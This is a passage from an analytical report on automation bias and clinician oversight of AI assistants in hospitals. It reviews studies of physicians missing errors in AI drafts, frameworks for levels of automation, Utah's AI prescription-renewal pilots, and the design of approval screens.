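Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that laboratory results can predict behaviour in such systems at all. In a response to the researcher Kaber, they argue that simple and complex technologies differ in kind, and that complex systems behave in ways nobody can deduce from their parts. On this view, researchers should observe realistic work first and draw design principles from it. The argument fits a hospital ward well, because a physician there, unlike a student alone at a computer, has nurses, pharmacists and the patient to notice what the screen leaves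 out.

Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked experts in realistic settings, but they raise five objections to the simulator study. The most serious is that a plant valve failed, while the procedure system that helped the crew kept working. The lumberjack effect is about people relying on support that fails, so one would expect a working support system to help the crew deal with a broken valve.

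The simulator crew in the nuclear study resembles a physician whose patient has got worse and whose assistant correctly reports the 07:10 potassium result. In that situation, more help from the assistant may well improve the response. The study doesn't show how people cope when the assistant itself fails, for example by building the plan on yesterday's result.

The second objection is to the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew how important different readings were in a given situation. Wickens and colleagues argue that this partly tests general knowledge of the plant, and that operators also need to know the current readings. For example, a physician who knows that potassium matters for a patient on spironolactone may still not know the patient's potassium level that morning.

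The other three objections are more technical. The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare gains with losses. Each condition had only eight crews, which may be too few to reveal a real difference. Operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave more weight to the performance measures, which showed no such trend.

These are good reasons to doubt that the study refutes the effect, but they don't show that the effect occurs in realistic work. Wickens and colleagues call that an open question, which carries some weight because several of them produced the original meta-analysis. *Impact of Automation*, by Balfe and colleagues, also complicates the question. They tested different levels of automation in a complex control environment, and workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions. Performance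 varied least between people at the highest level, although a middle level also brought much of the benefit.

A hospital should therefore treat loss of awareness as a plausible risk and test for it in its own setting. It has no good basis for assuming that each added function reduces awareness by a fixed amount, or that experienced staff are immune.

### How physicians handle flawed drafts and advice

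Automation bias can lead a physician to sign the spironolactone order, which researchers call an error of commission. It can also lead the physician to leave out the repeat potassium test, an error of omission, because nothing on the screen shows that the test was never booked.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds in a simulated inbox. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians edited out each error before sending the reply.

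On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the errors. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors as a misspelt medicine name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, as a stomach bug. Only five physicians flagged this last error.

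Between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so for each draft, at least four physicians must have made edits but left the error in. A hospital that takes editing as proof of careful review would overlook these failures.

Medical Economics reports that 95% of the physicians found the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. They gave these answers after a session in which most of them had sent dangerous advice to imaginary patients, so satisfaction surveys are poor evidence that review is working.

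The study had only 20 participants, so if 13 of them miss an error, the true rate among similar physicians could plausibly be from about 43% to 82%. The study also had no group that wrote replies from scratch, and some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even without a draft. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant. That fits Bainbridge's argument, but the study didn't vary the proportion of faulty drafts, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

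Clinicians in real clinics can also ignore a draft, which the simulation gave them less opportunity to do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed record logs for 75 health professionals at a large New York health system, where overall use of the drafts was 19.4%. A clinician who ignores a bad draft avoids its errors, but low overall use offers no protection when a clinician does choose a draft, perhaps because it reads well and the inbox is full.

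*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports the best trial of flawed advice so far. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources.

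The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the recommendations unaltered. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know the group assignments scored the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The researchers also recorded whether the physician's first choice of diagnosis was correct. The preprint of the trial gives these results:

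| Measure | Sound advice | Flawed advice | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Subtracting one published average from the other gives a raw difference of 11.6 points. The 14-point figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other factors, because with so few physicians, chance can easily make one group stronger than the other. Anyone quoting it should say that it is adjusted.

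Averaging over all six cases probably understates how much the flawed advice lowered reasoning scores. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where everyone had sound advice, the whole raw gap comes from the other three, where it would be about 23 points. Also, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial can't show how much of the gap is automation bias, because it had no third group working without AI. Sound recommendations may have raised one group's scores, and flawed ones may have lowered the other's. If physicians working alone would have scored 75%, most of the gap would be the benefit of good advice. If they would have scored 85%, nearly all of it would be harm from flawed advice.

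After 20 hours of training, and with more than twelve minutes per case, physicians in the trial were still considerably less accurate with flawed advice than with sound advice. This doesn't show that training is useless, since every participant had it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy with 72 physicians.

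### How far the evidence applies to agents

Neither experiment involved an agent. A physician reading a written case has the relevant facts on the page, and one reviewing a message draft can compare it with the patient's message. Errors should be harder to catch when an agent drafts a discharge plan, because the decisive fact may be in a letter that neither the agent nor the physician has opened, and the patient's condition can change before the physician signs the plan.

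Other differences make errors more likely to be caught in practice than in these studies. A ward physician may have known the patient for days, and a pharmacist or nurse may question a bad order. Clinicians also have a stronger reason to be careful with real patients than with imaginary ones. The detection rates from these studies are therefore useful as warnings, but a hospital shouldn't enter them in a safety case as estimates of its own performance.

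Few studies have followed clinicians as they work with real patients to examine the out-of-the-loop problem. Research on clinicians working with AI has focused more on diagnosis, where there is often a correct answer to score against. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, of which 88 concerned diagnosis. Only 11 concerned administration and documentation, the category closest to note-drafting software, and only four of those compared output quality with an external standard.

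About 86% of the 140 studies reported positive results, on outcomes ranging from accuracy to whether users liked the system. Strong and colleagues warn against treating this figure as an estimate of how well the collaboration works, because the studies measured very different things, usually over short periods. The results still fit the routine side of the trade-off, where automation helps most people most of the time. Strong and colleagues also found that studies often discussed patient safety but rarely tested it.

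In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the strongest recent claim about agents, that supervising them damages the abilities supervision requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Their reasons include the volume of material an agent produces and the repeated requests for approval, which can lead people to approve without much thought. This is a position paper, which argues for a view using other people's research.

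Most of the evidence cited comes from outside medicine. One example is research on experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A physician could make the same mistake with an order that passes the drug-interaction check, since passing means only that the check found no interactions. The comparison is reasonable, but it is not a finding about physicians.

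Mitchell and colleagues cite one clearly clinical source, a 2017 study of alert fatigue by Ancker and colleagues, to support tracking how often supervisors override a machine. Alert fatigue means that clinicians respond less to warnings as they receive more of them. The study concerns alerts in a decision-support system, so it doesn't show that supervising an agent reduces a clinician's awareness of the patient.

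Two of their other claims need more caution. They cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays, a very different task from a physician checking a medicine list. They also raise the possibility of a feedback loop in which tired supervisors approve fluent but poor plans and developers then train the system on those approvals. A hospital can reduce this risk by asking its vendor whether clinicians' approvals are used for training, and by not treating a signature as proof that a plan was good.

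Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. This is a sensible reason not to rely on adaptation, though it doesn't prove adaptation will fail. Whether clinicians lose skill over months of use is a separate question that needs studies lasting that long.

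### How many errors still get through

A better assistant makes fewer errors, but its reviewers may also catch a smaller share of them. The number that gets through depends on both:

missed errors = actions × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an assistant prepares 200 actions a day and 3% are wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of these six errors, they miss an average of 2.4 a day. The vendor then improves the assistant so that only 1% of its actions are wrong. With only two errors a day to find, reviewers' detection rate falls to 30%, and they miss 1.4 a day. Errors have fallen by two-thirds but missed errors by less than half, so a hospital can't judge safety from the assistant's accuracy alone.

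| | Before the improvement | After the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions per day | 6 | 2 |
| Errors caught per day | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Errors missed per day | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Actions reviewed for each error caught | 56 | 333 |

The better assistant still makes patients safer in this example. Even if reviewers caught nothing, two errors a day would reach patients, fewer than the 2.4 before. The assistant makes two-thirds fewer errors, but the number that reach patients falls by only about 42%. A business case that promised a two-thirds reduction in harm would overstate the benefit, even if every missed error were equally serious.

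The gain can also disappear if the hospital gives a trusted assistant more work. At an error rate of 1% and a detection rate of 30%, about 343 actions a day would produce the original 2.4 missed errors. At 400 actions a day, 2.8 errors would reach patients, more than before the assistant became more accurate.

The detection rate matters just as much before the improvement. If reviewers caught errors only as often as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation, they would miss about four of the original six each day. A hospital that assumes its reviewers catch 60% of errors, without measuring the rate, could be underestimating the number they miss by about 40%.

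Reviewers' detection rate can fall even when they are as attentive as before. Of the original six errors, reviewers caught 3.6 and missed 2.4. Suppose the upgrade removes three of the errors they would have caught and one they would have missed. They now catch 0.6 and miss 1.4, so their detection rate drops to 30% because most of the errors removed were ones they would have caught. A hospital can check for a real loss of attention by testing reviewers before and after the upgrade on equally difficult seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in test material.

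## Deciding what the assistant may do without asking

Reviewers have limited time, so careful review of dangerous actions depends on deciding which other actions don't need approval. Reviewing the 200 actions a day that the hypothetical assistant prepares would take six hours and forty minutes at two minutes each. If 150 of those actions could safely go ahead without approval, reviewers could spend eight minutes on each of the other 50 in the same total time.

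### Gathering, analysing, choosing and acting

The usual starting point is *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by the human factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. It separates the four stages that the lumberjack meta-analysis later used to rank systems: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, so an assistant can collect test results entirely by itself and still leave every choice of treatment to the physician.

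The paper grades choosing and acting on a ten-level scale that Sheridan had helped devise in the 1970s. At level 1 the person gets no help from the computer. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, which is how a pended order works. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

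Level 6 suits a ward badly, although it looks like a reasonable compromise. If the physician spends the veto period with a patient who is bleeding, the software proceeds as though the physician had approved the action.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advise designers to look first at how a level of automation affects people, including their workload, awareness, complacency and skills, and then at how reliable it is and how harmful its errors could be. They accept high levels of automation for gathering and analysing information, provided it is reliable, but are more cautious about automating decisions with serious consequences. A hospital could take this to mean that an assistant that only reads and summarises needs no limits.

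That would be a mistake, because gathering supplies what the clinician perceives and analysis supplies much of what they understand. The 2000 paper distinguishes highlighting, in which software marks important items and leaves the rest visible, from filtering, in which the person sees only what the software selected. An assistant that searches a record filters by default. In the heart-failure case, the assistant left out the cardiologist's letter while gathering information, before it had proposed anything. A physician who then made every decision personally would still have decided without the letter.

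In the meta-analysis, losses were steepest when automation also chose the action, so reading and summarising are probably safer to hand over, though they still need limits.

### Five questions for each action

The hospital first needs a list of everything the assistant can do, with narrow entries. "Manage medicines" is too broad, because renewing, restarting and stopping a drug carry different risks. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, call the distinction between recommending and executing critical, and want explicit approval from a clinician for high-impact actions. Theirs is a viewpoint article rather than a study, and a hospital still has to work out which actions are high-impact. Five questions help with that:

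1. Can it be undone? The answer has to be about the patient and not the software. Cancelling an order removes it from the record, but does nothing for a patient who has already swallowed the tablet.
2. How soon could it do harm? This matters in relation to when somebody will next look. If harm would take weeks and a nurse visits in three days, there is a chance to catch the error.
3. Would an error show? A duplicate appointment prompts a phone call from the patient. High potassium often causes no symptoms until it disturbs the heart's rhythm, and a test that nobody ordered leaves nothing to notice.
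4. Does doing it teach the clinician something about the patient? Booking transport home doesn't. Comparing two medicine lists does, because the clinician finds out that they disagree and wonders why.
5. Would asking delay needed care? The hospital should answer this for nights and weekends as well as weekday mornings.

Adding the answers into a score would be misleading, because a good answer to one question doesn't cancel a bad answer to another. An action that is hard to undo and could do harm before anyone notices needs approval, even if the clinician learns nothing from doing it. In an emergency where waiting is more dangerous than a mistake, the assistant may act without approval, but only within tight limits, and it must alert someone at once. If the clinician learns something important from doing the work, they should keep part of it. Most other actions can go ahead, either within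 set limits or with a review afterwards.

| Action | Can it be undone? | How soon could it harm? | Would an error show? | Does doing it teach? | Would asking delay care? | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting new results by urgency | Yes | Within hours, if a critical result ends up low on the list | Rarely | A little | Yes | Act within bounds |
| Summarising the chart before discharge | Until someone relies on it | Hours to days | Rarely | A lot | Slightly | Act within bounds; the clinician reads the newest results directly |
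| Booking a follow-up appointment | Yes | Weeks | Usually | No | Slightly | Act, with review afterwards |
| Ordering a repeat potassium test in hospital | Until someone draws the blood | Little harm likely | Usually | Somewhat | Yes, at night | Act within bounds |
| Renewing a long-term blood-pressure drug | Until the patient takes it | Days to weeks | Not always | Somewhat | Yes, if the tablets are running out | Approval first |
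| Restarting spironolactone | Until the patient takes it | Days | Often not until late | A lot | Rarely | Approval first; the clinician makes the choice |

These answers are judgements that a physician, a nurse and a pharmacist should make together, using the hospital's own incident reports.

A bad sort could put the 07:10 potassium result below thirty routine ones, even though sorting looks like the most harmless task in the table. Asking permission for each sort would defeat its purpose, so limits on the assistant have to prevent this instead. The assistant may reorder results but never hide them, and a fixed rule outside the model keeps critical values at the top.

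Approval alone is a weak safeguard for spironolactone because a physician can approve the finished order without learning why the cardiologist stopped the drug. Deciding at 02:00 has no benefit, since the patient isn't going home until daytime. The assistant could collect both medicine lists and the latest potassium value, and leave the physician to decide whether to restart the drug. This is a lower level of automation on Sheridan's scale than a pended order.

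Splitting an action can also help when two answers conflict. When a patient is about to run out of blood-pressure tablets, the hospital might let the assistant arrange a few days' supply immediately and require approval for the rest.

### The costs of asking, reviewing later and setting bounds

Requiring approval before the assistant acts can stop an error before it reaches the patient, but how often it does so depends on what share of errors the reviewers catch. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 renewals, 1% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 30% of the wrong ones. Approval then prevents three bad renewals. If waiting for approval also leaves 20 patients without their medication for several days, the hospital has to decide whether three bad renewals are worse than 20 gaps in treatment. The bad renewals are probably worse if the drug can stop the heart, but probably not if it is a mild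 skin cream.

Asking also adds to the clinician's work. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, argue that tools can increase workload if clinicians must interpret the output, decide on the next step and carry it out by hand. They want agents that act within permitted scopes and pass difficult cases to people. Their paper is a roadmap for kidney care and doesn't measure how much work such agents would save.

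Reviewing the assistant's actions afterwards avoids the delay of prior approval, but it works only if somebody can still correct the error. A weekly review is soon enough for an appointment two months away, but not for a drug that could cause harm within days. Many schemes also move from reviewing everything to reviewing a sample, which can reveal common faults but does little to protect a particular patient. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerously wrong and a service handles 1,000 a month, a reviewer who samples 10% will see such an error about once every ten months.

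When an assistant acts within set bounds, ordinary software checks each action against fixed rules before allowing it. The rules might list the permitted drugs, cap the dose and require a recent blood test. The check is fast, and reviewers see only the cases that break a rule. Dinc and Ardic sketch a version for warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and needs regular blood tests. Their hypothetical agent monitors the results, alerts staff immediately to critical values and schedules a review of borderline ones, but a person must approve any change of dose.

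Bounds protect only against dangers that somebody foresaw. Suppose a hospital lets its assistant restart spironolactone if the patient's potassium was 5.0 or lower within the past 24 hours. In the heart-failure case, the rule would have allowed the drug at 02:00, because the previous morning's result was 5.0 and less than a day old, but would have blocked it at 07:10. Such a rule has to run again when the action takes effect, and even then it doesn't take the cardiologist's letter into account.

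Showing clinicians only the exceptions also reduces their awareness of the patient. When an exception arises, the clinician has not been following the patient, much like the operator Bainbridge describes who has to take over an automated process in an emergency.

### Devices that already act alone

Medicine has accepted some machines that adjust treatment without a person approving each change. An automated insulin delivery system for people with diabetes connects a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a control program. The sensor takes a reading every few minutes, and the program raises or lowers the background dose in response. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such system in 2016. It was called a "hybrid" because the wearer still had to enter meals.

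The answers to the first two questions count against automating insulin delivery, because a dose can't be taken back and too much can make a person lose consciousness within hours. The other answers make automation acceptable. A person can't approve a change every few minutes all night, and an error usually shows in the next few glucose readings. The software also limits how much insulin it can give, and if it loses the sensor signal, it can return to a preset rate and alert the wearer.

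An implantable defibrillator, which shocks the heart out of a deadly rhythm, is an even clearer case because the patient could die while the device waited for permission.

The FDA's 2023 guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, covers machines that measure something in the body and adjust treatment in response. It treats the operator as part of the system and recommends that manufacturers consider that operators may rely too heavily on the device, lose track of the patient's condition and lose the skill to take over. The recommendations are not legally binding, but they show that the FDA already regards lost awareness as a hazard to design against, even when the machine controls a single variable.

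These devices are weak precedents for an assistant that plans discharges. The insulin system measures the effect of its action almost at once. After a patient goes home on spironolactone, nobody measures potassium until the next blood test, and in the heart-failure case the record had rejected that test. These precedents support letting an assistant act alone where it has a narrow task, a reliable measurement and quick feedback, all of which are missing when it restarts a drug from an old list.

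### Utah's prescription renewals

The most relevant live trial is in Utah, which agreed in January 2026 to let software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

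The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and whether the patient has had the right blood tests. It can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but cannot start a new one or change a dose. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the software sends a case to a physician if the prescription details conflict or the patient's condition raises concern. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system.

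The agreement uses all three regimes. Bounds apply throughout, while physicians first review each action before it happens, then afterwards, and finally review only a sample. A newer Utah pilot follows the same pattern for acne. Software from Nolla Health can write a patient's first prescription, but only for eight medicines applied to the skin, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports.

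| Physician review | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every case, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| A sample, monthly | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes much lighter review in the pilot's second phase, when Doctronic samples 10% of cases. The difference is theoretical for now, since Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, said in October that a physician still had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy.

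The latest published results cover the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other cases, the first physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the request. At least one of the two physicians agreed with 97% of the recommendations. When the software declined to renew and passed the case on, physicians considered the decision appropriate in 69% of cases and too cautious in 31%.

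At these rates, every 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of these, and about 22 would have the support of neither physician. Without prior review, all 65 would go to the pharmacy even though a physician wanted more information first.

The 97% figure is generous because the second review could turn a "no" into a "yes", but nobody took a second look at the renewals the first physician had approved. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they were judging recommendations the software had already made, which is when automation bias occurs. Their agreement therefore doesn't establish that the recommendations were accurate. The state has begun an independent review, which should be more informative.

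An earlier status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said about three months in that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the software, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

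Even if the first phase had no serious errors in 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 80. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that before oversight can decrease, Nolla's software must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", meaning patients who shouldn't have the drug. That is a clearer test than a patient count, but if only four of the first 100 patients have a hard stop, the software can meet the hard-stop requirement by catching those four.

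Doctronic can also adjust its software to approve renewals more often. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the "overly cautious" cases made this possible. The change would spare some patients a delay, but the company would need to check that the software didn't also approve more renewals that a physician would question.

The sharpest dispute is about what information the software has. On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state to complain that it had learned of the agreement late and to recommend suspending the pilot immediately. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused because a physician was reviewing every decision, but it kept the power to change or cancel the pilot.

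The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considers whether the software should need the patient's full record. It acknowledges that a dispensing record lacks laboratory trends and hospital discharge summaries. A doctor may have stopped a drug at a recent visit while the old prescription still looks active, which is almost exactly what happened with spironolactone in the invented case.

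The office nevertheless recommended encouraging access to the record rather than requiring it. Its best argument is that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Covering clinicians work through queues of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from the dispensing history. A strict requirement would also shut out some patients who have no regular doctor, and their only alternative to an imperfect renewal may be going without medicine. By one estimate, about 22% of Utah adults have no regular doctor.

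Two of the memorandum's other arguments are weaker. One is that physicians review every renewal, but they do so only during the first phase. The other is that the permitted list excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring, but the list attached to the agreement includes spironolactone, which treats heart failure and high blood pressure. Clinicians routinely check potassium and kidney function in patients who take it. The state has since dropped two drugs from the list, but HealthDay doesn't name them.

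The memorandum's proposals for riskier drugs are more useful to a hospital than its general argument, because they match the limits on each drug to its risks. It would remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, altogether. For the blood thinner apixaban, it proposes questions about bleeding before every refill, a first supply of only 30 days, a physician visit at about day 90 and current lab results on file. For chlorthalidone, another diuretic, it proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. A hospital that adopted this approach should add spironolactone, which needs at least as much care.

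### How much autonomy people in the field accept

Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 people in the United States who had worked with healthcare AI. One said, "we don't like autonomy here." Another described current clinical systems as "0% autonomous", and nearly all the others confirmed that people had to oversee them, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions.

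Their reasons were partly technical. One participant had asked a system several times which clinical trials a patient could join, and the answer was sometimes four and sometimes none. Others talked about liability, since the surgeon is still "on the hook" when the software is wrong. Improving the model would make its answers more consistent but wouldn't settle who is responsible for a mistake.

The interviewees were more comfortable with documentation, billing and insurance approvals, where they thought errors did less harm. But they still thought notes could cause harm, and the head of a healthcare AI company warned that putting AI-written histories straight into permanent records would eventually cause terrible mistakes. This supports counting a draft note as an action when deciding what the assistant may do without asking, even though drafting a note doesn't involve giving anyone a drug.

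Several participants' answers also fit the five questions. One would tolerate a moderate error rate in primary care, where a later visit can correct a mistake, but not in an emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible. Another thought that nobody would ever want an agent to go from diagnosis to prescription. In Nolla's pilot, an agent now does something close to that for acne, but physicians check the first 100 patients, and the agent can prescribe only from a short list of low-risk creams and gels.

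The study reflects the views of people who build and study these systems better than those of clinicians in general. Most participants were researchers, developers or executives, and the study lists only two as clinical end users, a nurse practitioner and a medical student. The interviews ended in December 2025, just before Utah's first pilot began.

Having a person in the process also doesn't show that the person is checking well. One interviewee described an assistant that helps program deep brain stimulation, a treatment that sends electrical pulses into the brain through implanted wires. The assistant cut the clinician's time from fifteen minutes per patient to five, and the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. To know whether the time saved is worth it, the clinic would have to measure how many bad settings the clinician catches in five minutes and in fifteen.

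## Designing the approval step

A hospital that requires a clinician's approval to restart spironolactone still has to design the approval step. The simplest design is a finished plan with a "Sign" button under it, but the physician in the heart-failure case could press that button at 07:15 without seeing the 07:10 potassium result. Whether the physician thinks about the patient before signing depends partly on the designers, who choose what appears first on the screen, which items stand out and how many items one click approves. It also depends on how much time the hospital gives the physician.

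### Asking for the clinician's view first

People who see a suggested answer before working out their own tend to stay close to the suggestion, an effect psychologists call anchoring. To counter this, the physician could record a decision before seeing the assistant's plan.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders with 70 US physicians. They set up GPT-4 as a diagnostic partner and gave each physician an hour to work through up to six written cases. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references such as PubMed, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers. The system could also produce a table showing where the two opinions agreed and differed.

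| How the physicians worked | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary references only (the second group's first answers) | 75% |
| Own answer first, then the AI's | 82% |
| The AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a real patient.

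This seems to favour showing the proposal first, but the AI alone outscored the physicians working without it, so anyone who simply followed it would have done well. The researchers didn't plant errors in its advice. The trial therefore doesn't show which order works better when the proposal is wrong, and an approval step exists mainly to catch wrong proposals.

Asking for the physician's answer first also leaves a useful record. Everett and colleagues could see that scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician read the AI's opinion and fell in 12. A hospital that stores first answers can check how often the assistant changes a clinician's mind and whether the change was for the better.

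Physicians who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds, or about 15%. That much extra time is practical for one or two dangerous decisions per patient, but not for every item on a long list.

The order also affects the AI's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first and 48% of the time when it had already received the clinician's answer, even though its instructions told it to analyse the case independently. A physician may therefore feel reassured by a "second opinion" that partly repeats their own.

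In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem in eight models on 61 published cases. When the input included an expert's reasoning, the models listed the correct diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. When it included the reasoning of a clinician who had missed the diagnosis, they listed it 5.4 points less often, and for GPT-4o the drop was 29.8 points. The models also repeated the misguided clinician's harmful suggestions. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the suggestions that reviewers had rated as potentially fatal, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%. Newer models may do better, but results varied enough between models that a hospital should test the one it uses.

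A hospital can guard against both kinds of anchoring by letting the assistant finish its plan before it receives the clinician's view, and by hiding that plan until the clinician has answered. An assistant that works overnight already meets the first condition. In the heart-failure case, the physician would open a screen with both medicine lists and the newest potassium value, and choose "restart", "don't restart" or "need more information". The assistant's plan would appear only after that. If the plan includes the drug and the physician has chosen not to restart it, the disagreement serves as a warning.

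### Questions that force reflection

Asking clinicians for their own answer before showing the AI's advice is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before accepting advice. Other versions impose a short wait or hide the advice until the user asks for it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI advised them and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. On the questions where it was wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who were immediately shown its advice and explanation did so 8% of the time, and those with a forcing design did so 27% of the time. The forcing designs thus prevented a little under half of the drop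 in accuracy caused by the bad advice.

Across all questions, however, people with forcing functions were about as accurate as people who saw the advice immediately (57% versus 56%). Since they did much better when the AI was wrong, they must have rejected more of its good advice. Rejecting good advice can also hurt a patient, so forcing functions belong on decisions where a wrong approval is much worse than a wrong refusal.

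Participants found the forcing designs more complex. The more someone liked and trusted their version of the AI, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. If a hospital lets pilot users vote on the approval screen, they could therefore choose the one that protects patients least. The benefit of the forcing designs was greater on average for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Forcing functions don't always work for clinical judgements. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

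The study most relevant to reviewing an agent's plan involved office work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and added no mental effort. However, participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Asking both kinds seemed no better and possibly worse.

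The ranking of these questions may differ in medicine. Asking what the discharge plan assumes about the patient's medicines leads to the outdated medication list, but asking what would happen if the patient's potassium were higher leads directly to the danger. The finding that more questions don't produce more thought probably does apply to medicine, so one question about one risky item is a sensible starting point.

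The wording of the approval step also affects whether the physician checks the patient's results. A physician can tick "I have considered kidney function" from habit, but has to look up the answer to "Is the latest potassium higher or lower than yesterday's?" because it varies between patients.

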